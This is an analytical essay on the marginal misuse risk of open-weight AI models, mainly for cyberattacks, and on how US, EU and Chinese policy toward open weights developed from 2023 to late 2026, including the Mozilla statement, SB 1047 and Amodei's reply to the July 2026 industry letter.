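In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and existing technology such as web search already make possible. Showing that a criminal could use an open model isn't enough to establish this added risk. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and bioweapons, and found that past studies mostly hadn't measured it. At least five of the paper's contributors had signed Mozilla's statement, so they weren't neutral. But they concluded only that the evidence was too weak to describe the added risk properly, not that open models were safe.

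Their framework has six steps. The first is to define the threat, because "cyberattacks" is too vague to analyse. For example, a criminal gang with moderate skills might download GLM-5.3, connect it to software that lets a model operate hacking tools by itself, and use it to attack hundreds of companies. The gang hopes to find one with a forgotten password or an outdated program, steal its data and demand a ransom.

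Gangs would still be a threat without open models, since they were doing this long before they had AI and can also get access to closed models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency explained that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to closed models to people who aren't supposed to have it. So if GLM-5.3 didn't exist, the gang might buy access to something better. This is good evidence that people abuse closed models too, although the company behind a closed model can at least look for the reseller's accounts and shut them down.

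According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and defenders could easily detect their frameworks on a network. A company that installs updates promptly and protects its passwords is therefore fairly safe from this gang, but many companies do neither.

There is also evidence that open models help attackers, and their lower price is the easiest advantage to measure. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the closed model AISI compared it with. For a gang that attacks hundreds of companies and expects to fail at most of them, this could matter more than a small difference in skill. If the gang runs the open model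 itself, it also doesn't risk having its account closed.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, as Blanco reported. That is somewhat reassuring, but the developer of a downloaded model has no record of what people do with it, so investigators may not find out which model an attacker used.

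By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that had made the cyber risks of AI look real. But disclosures aren't attacks, and a rush of them would also happen if defenders were using AI to find flaws before criminals did. In early November, British officials still hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks, but it didn't say how many involved open models and how many resold access.

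The fifth step is to ask how easily people can defend themselves against the added risk. Companies can use the same cheap models to search their own systems, and the thousand Linux patches suggest that this can work on a large scale. But the gang needs only one serious hole that a defender hasn't fixed, and somebody still has to install the patches. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Amodei had raised a similar objection about attackers and defenders in July.

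The framework's last step is to state the assumptions behind the answer. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. The NCSC thinks future attack frameworks may be harder to detect, which would weaken one of the best current defences. The answer also depends on how easily the gang could buy resold access instead.

For this gang, open models probably add a moderate amount of risk in 2026, mostly because they make familiar attacks cheaper and harder to shut down. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. That judgement would be hard to defend now without rechecking it, since the models they were writing about couldn't build a working exploit from start to finish. If companies managed to stop the resellers, closed models would be safer than they are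 today, and the risk that open models add would be larger even if the open models hadn't changed.

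## Did governments accept the argument?

Governments did little to restrict open models after 2023, as the signatories had hoped. It is much harder to show that they held back because of the statement, or because they believed openness makes AI safer.

### What "open" means

Mozilla and its allies began with the question they had postponed, which was what kind of openness they wanted. On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people for the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. Participants included LeCun, Raji, Kapoor and people from EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reported that supporters of openness still disagreed. Some favoured staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model. Others cared more about opening parts of the system besides the model, and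 others wanted every part to be as open as possible.

Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) wrote up the results in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. They cited Mozilla's statement to support their view that openness is "a global priority". They listed the parts of an AI system so that people could discuss each one separately, rather than drawing a line between open and closed.

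A model consists of datasets, code and weights. Each of these divides further. For example, a developer might publish the data for testing a model but not the data for training it. The model runs on chips and supporting software, and people use it through a product that includes an interface, usage logs and standing instructions to the model. One can also ask about each part's licence, documentation and safeguards.

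In 2026 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a paper that grew out of this work. Surman explained in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that he and his co-authors treat openness as a matter of degree and judge safety by the whole deployed system. For example, a hospital might summarise patient notes using a model with public weights and secret training data, filter the summaries for invented symptoms, and have a nurse check each one. Under this approach, people can describe exactly what is open, and the filter and the nurse count towards safety as much as the model does.

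Basdevant and colleagues had a good reason, taken from Narayanan and Kapoor, for looking beyond the model. The request a model receives often doesn't show whether the user means harm. A request for a polite email to a bank's customers could come from the bank or a fraudster, and an email provider's spam filter may be better at distinguishing the two.

But a criminal who downloads the weights also chooses what to build around them, and won't install the hospital's filter. The weights therefore matter more for misuse than for the hospital's errors. The paper also deliberately avoided saying how open any particular system should be. It gave governments the vocabulary that the statement lacked, but no rule for deciding which models a developer may release.

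### What governments decided in 2024 and 2025

The US Commerce Department was the first to consider open weights in detail, in a consultation that Biden had ordered the day before the statement came out. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, sent the department a letter with nearly 50 signatories. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories wanted officials to compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones, to regulate applications more than models, and to promote openness actively. They also didn't want national security agencies to make the policy alone. Mozilla itself added that companies' warnings about misuse hid "a clear agenda to stifle competition", an accusation LeCun had also made.

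In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It thought there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect more evidence, watch for signs of danger and keep the option of restrictions. It also assessed marginal risk, as the letter had requested.

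The NTIA consultation is probably the best evidence that the statement influenced a government. Surman and François had named it as the kind of process they wanted, their allies contributed to it, and the result was close to what they had asked for. But many companies and researchers asked for similar things, and officials could read the research on marginal risk without Mozilla's help. NTIA also accepted only that governments shouldn't restrict open weights yet, which is a much weaker claim than the statement's claim that openness is an antidote.

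California came closer to a law that signatories feared. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Mozilla (2024) published a letter of 8 August in which it, EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the bill's goals and its plan for public computing power, but objected to four things:

- The bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety without explaining clearly what that meant.
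- Developers would have to vouch for versions of their models that other people had modified.
- A new state agency would have wide discretion over which models the law covered.
- The definition of open source AI left out many of the ways developers actually release models.

The second objection matters most for open weights, because a developer who publishes them would be responsible for what strangers do with the model. The three organisations compared this to making the developer of a word processor promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for ordinary uses, but an AI model, unlike a word processor, could also help someone plan the kidnapping.

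A week later, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the new agency. Those changes dealt with two of the objections, but he credited Anthropic, which had also asked for changes. Mozilla was still unhappy with the bill when the legislature passed it on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Mozilla also wanted policymakers to pay more attention to how people use AI. But the veto was hardly an endorsement of the statement, since a law that covered smaller models could easily have been worse for open developers.

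The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer of a general-purpose model (roughly, a foundation model) can skip some technical documentation if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the weights and basic information about the model are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

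The EU accepts openness as a substitute for some paperwork, but not for testing. That position is compatible with Mozilla's statement, since the signatories never asked for powerful open models to go untested. European negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023, six weeks after the statement, but the European Parliament had already voted for a narrower open-source exemption that June. The French government and Mistral were also lobbying for lighter rules, so the timing is weak evidence of Mozilla's influence.

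By the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, politicians were publicly praising open source AI. Mozilla chairwoman Mitchell Baker, writing in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, welcomed supportive speeches by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi. She also welcomed Current AI, a partnership with an initial $400 million for public-interest AI, and ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools. Baker wrote that the Bletchley summit had framed open source as a risk, which is a little unfair because the summit's official summary also mentioned the benefits of open source.

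The personal connections are clearest at the Paris summit. Baker sat on its steering committee, and Anne Bouverot, who had signed the statement, was Macron's envoy for the summit. But France also wanted to promote Mistral and would probably have favoured open models anyway. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final declaration, for reasons that had little to do with open weights.

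President Trump's administration came to support open models for a different reason. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release them, partly because they could become global standards, but a year later the most popular open models were Chinese.

### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it rivalled the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead in AI.

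ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising a 20 July Axios report, also described milder options, namely limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure. The Commerce Department had also looked into putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. According to the report, this would effectively block Americans from using the labs' technology without a licence. That seems doubtful for published weights, since Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3 and people could still download the model.

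### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open weights as his first post on X. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 companies and industry organisations behind it. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August. Mozilla, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

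The 2023 statement was signed by individuals, including critics of Meta and people who study discrimination, while the new letter was signed by companies and organisations. Most of the companies had money at stake. Forlini pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other people's models, benefit from cheap ones. She suggested that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models a company could offer, since OpenAI had already had to work closely with officials before one release. DoorDash signed while two congressional committees were investigating its use of Chinese models.

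The purpose had also changed. In 2023, the signatories wanted openness to be a global priority for the sake of safety. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about American prosperity, competition and customers who don't want to depend on one supplier. Safety comes fairly late, and its signatories claimed more cautiously that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and security. They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

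Their requests were also more specific. They wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique, and wanted the law to target only unlawful copying. They did not repeat the 2023 signatories' request for better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems.

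The letter doesn't mention China, even though the reported ban was on Chinese models. A politician could agree with nearly every sentence in it, promote American open models and still ban Kimi K3.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control.

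Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether American companies use Chinese models or whether a model's weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army.

He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue the wrong goals. He thought open weights could make these risks worse, wherever the model came from. But he saw no point in stopping American businesses from using the models, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. I see no obvious reply to this argument when the concern is misuse, so supporters of a ban would have to rely on other arguments, such as dependence on China.

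Amodei wanted the government to keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The limits on chips and distillation would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his proposals are partly self-interested, though a ban might have helped the company more.

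Amodei's main disagreement with the letter was over whether broad access to advanced AI would help attackers or defenders more. The signatories had argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He thought the American Covid vaccine programme had shown that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

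The signatories' argument works better for software than for biology. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, but a hospital that learns how somebody might build a virus still has no vaccine. The letter contains no answer to this. But Amodei's claim about biology was a forecast, and he offered no test results to support it. He wanted testing to settle the question.

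Defenders can also get access to strong models whose weights aren't public, as some did with Mythos Preview, although Anthropic is unlikely to make a small hospital one of the first to get access.

Amodei's mandatory testing rule could work like a ban on openly releasing the most dangerous models. If a very capable open model fails the tests because people can strip out its safeguards, its developer may only be able to fix the problem by keeping the weights private, though Amodei did mention research into safer ways of training open models. He also admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to agree.

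### Where policy stood in December 2026

The White House didn't adopt Amodei's rule. On 4 August it showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing before release that exempted open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covered closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and open models might face review later if they became much more capable. The exemption was good news for the signatories of the July letter, but the plan was already close to completion four days after they published it.

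In October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a de facto licensing system and wrote that it was unclear which models it covered. In 2023, supporters of open models had feared that licensing would shut them out and protect the closed labs. By 2026, the closest thing to federal licensing seemed to apply to the closed labs but not to American open models.

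On 20 November, however, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open models, as they once had on cheap Huawei equipment. The chairmen also cited break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative.

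An American alternative would reduce dependence on China. It wouldn't do much about criminals, who could download the American model just as easily.

In November, Trump administration officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described disclosure as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

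The government acted more firmly on chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that a rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their advanced American chips. The rule is close to what Amodei wanted, and it fits the argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips may slow the next Chinese model, but it doesn't affect Kimi K3.

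The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to both Chinese and American models. The House committees say some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A model with such a licence probably wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemption, even if anyone could download its weights.

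China's position has also been mixed. In July, Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, but also for security and control (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). That month, officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

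In October, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments due by 15 November. The draft excludes technology that developers have already made public. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences with almost no wait for new open releases. But the proposals would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. A general model like GLM-5.3 can find flaws and build exploits, so the effect on open releases will depend largely on how officials apply those categories.

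Exporters of the listed technologies have to register until the final rules take effect. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Foreigners could therefore still expect new Chinese open models, but the Chinese government had given itself a way to hold one back.
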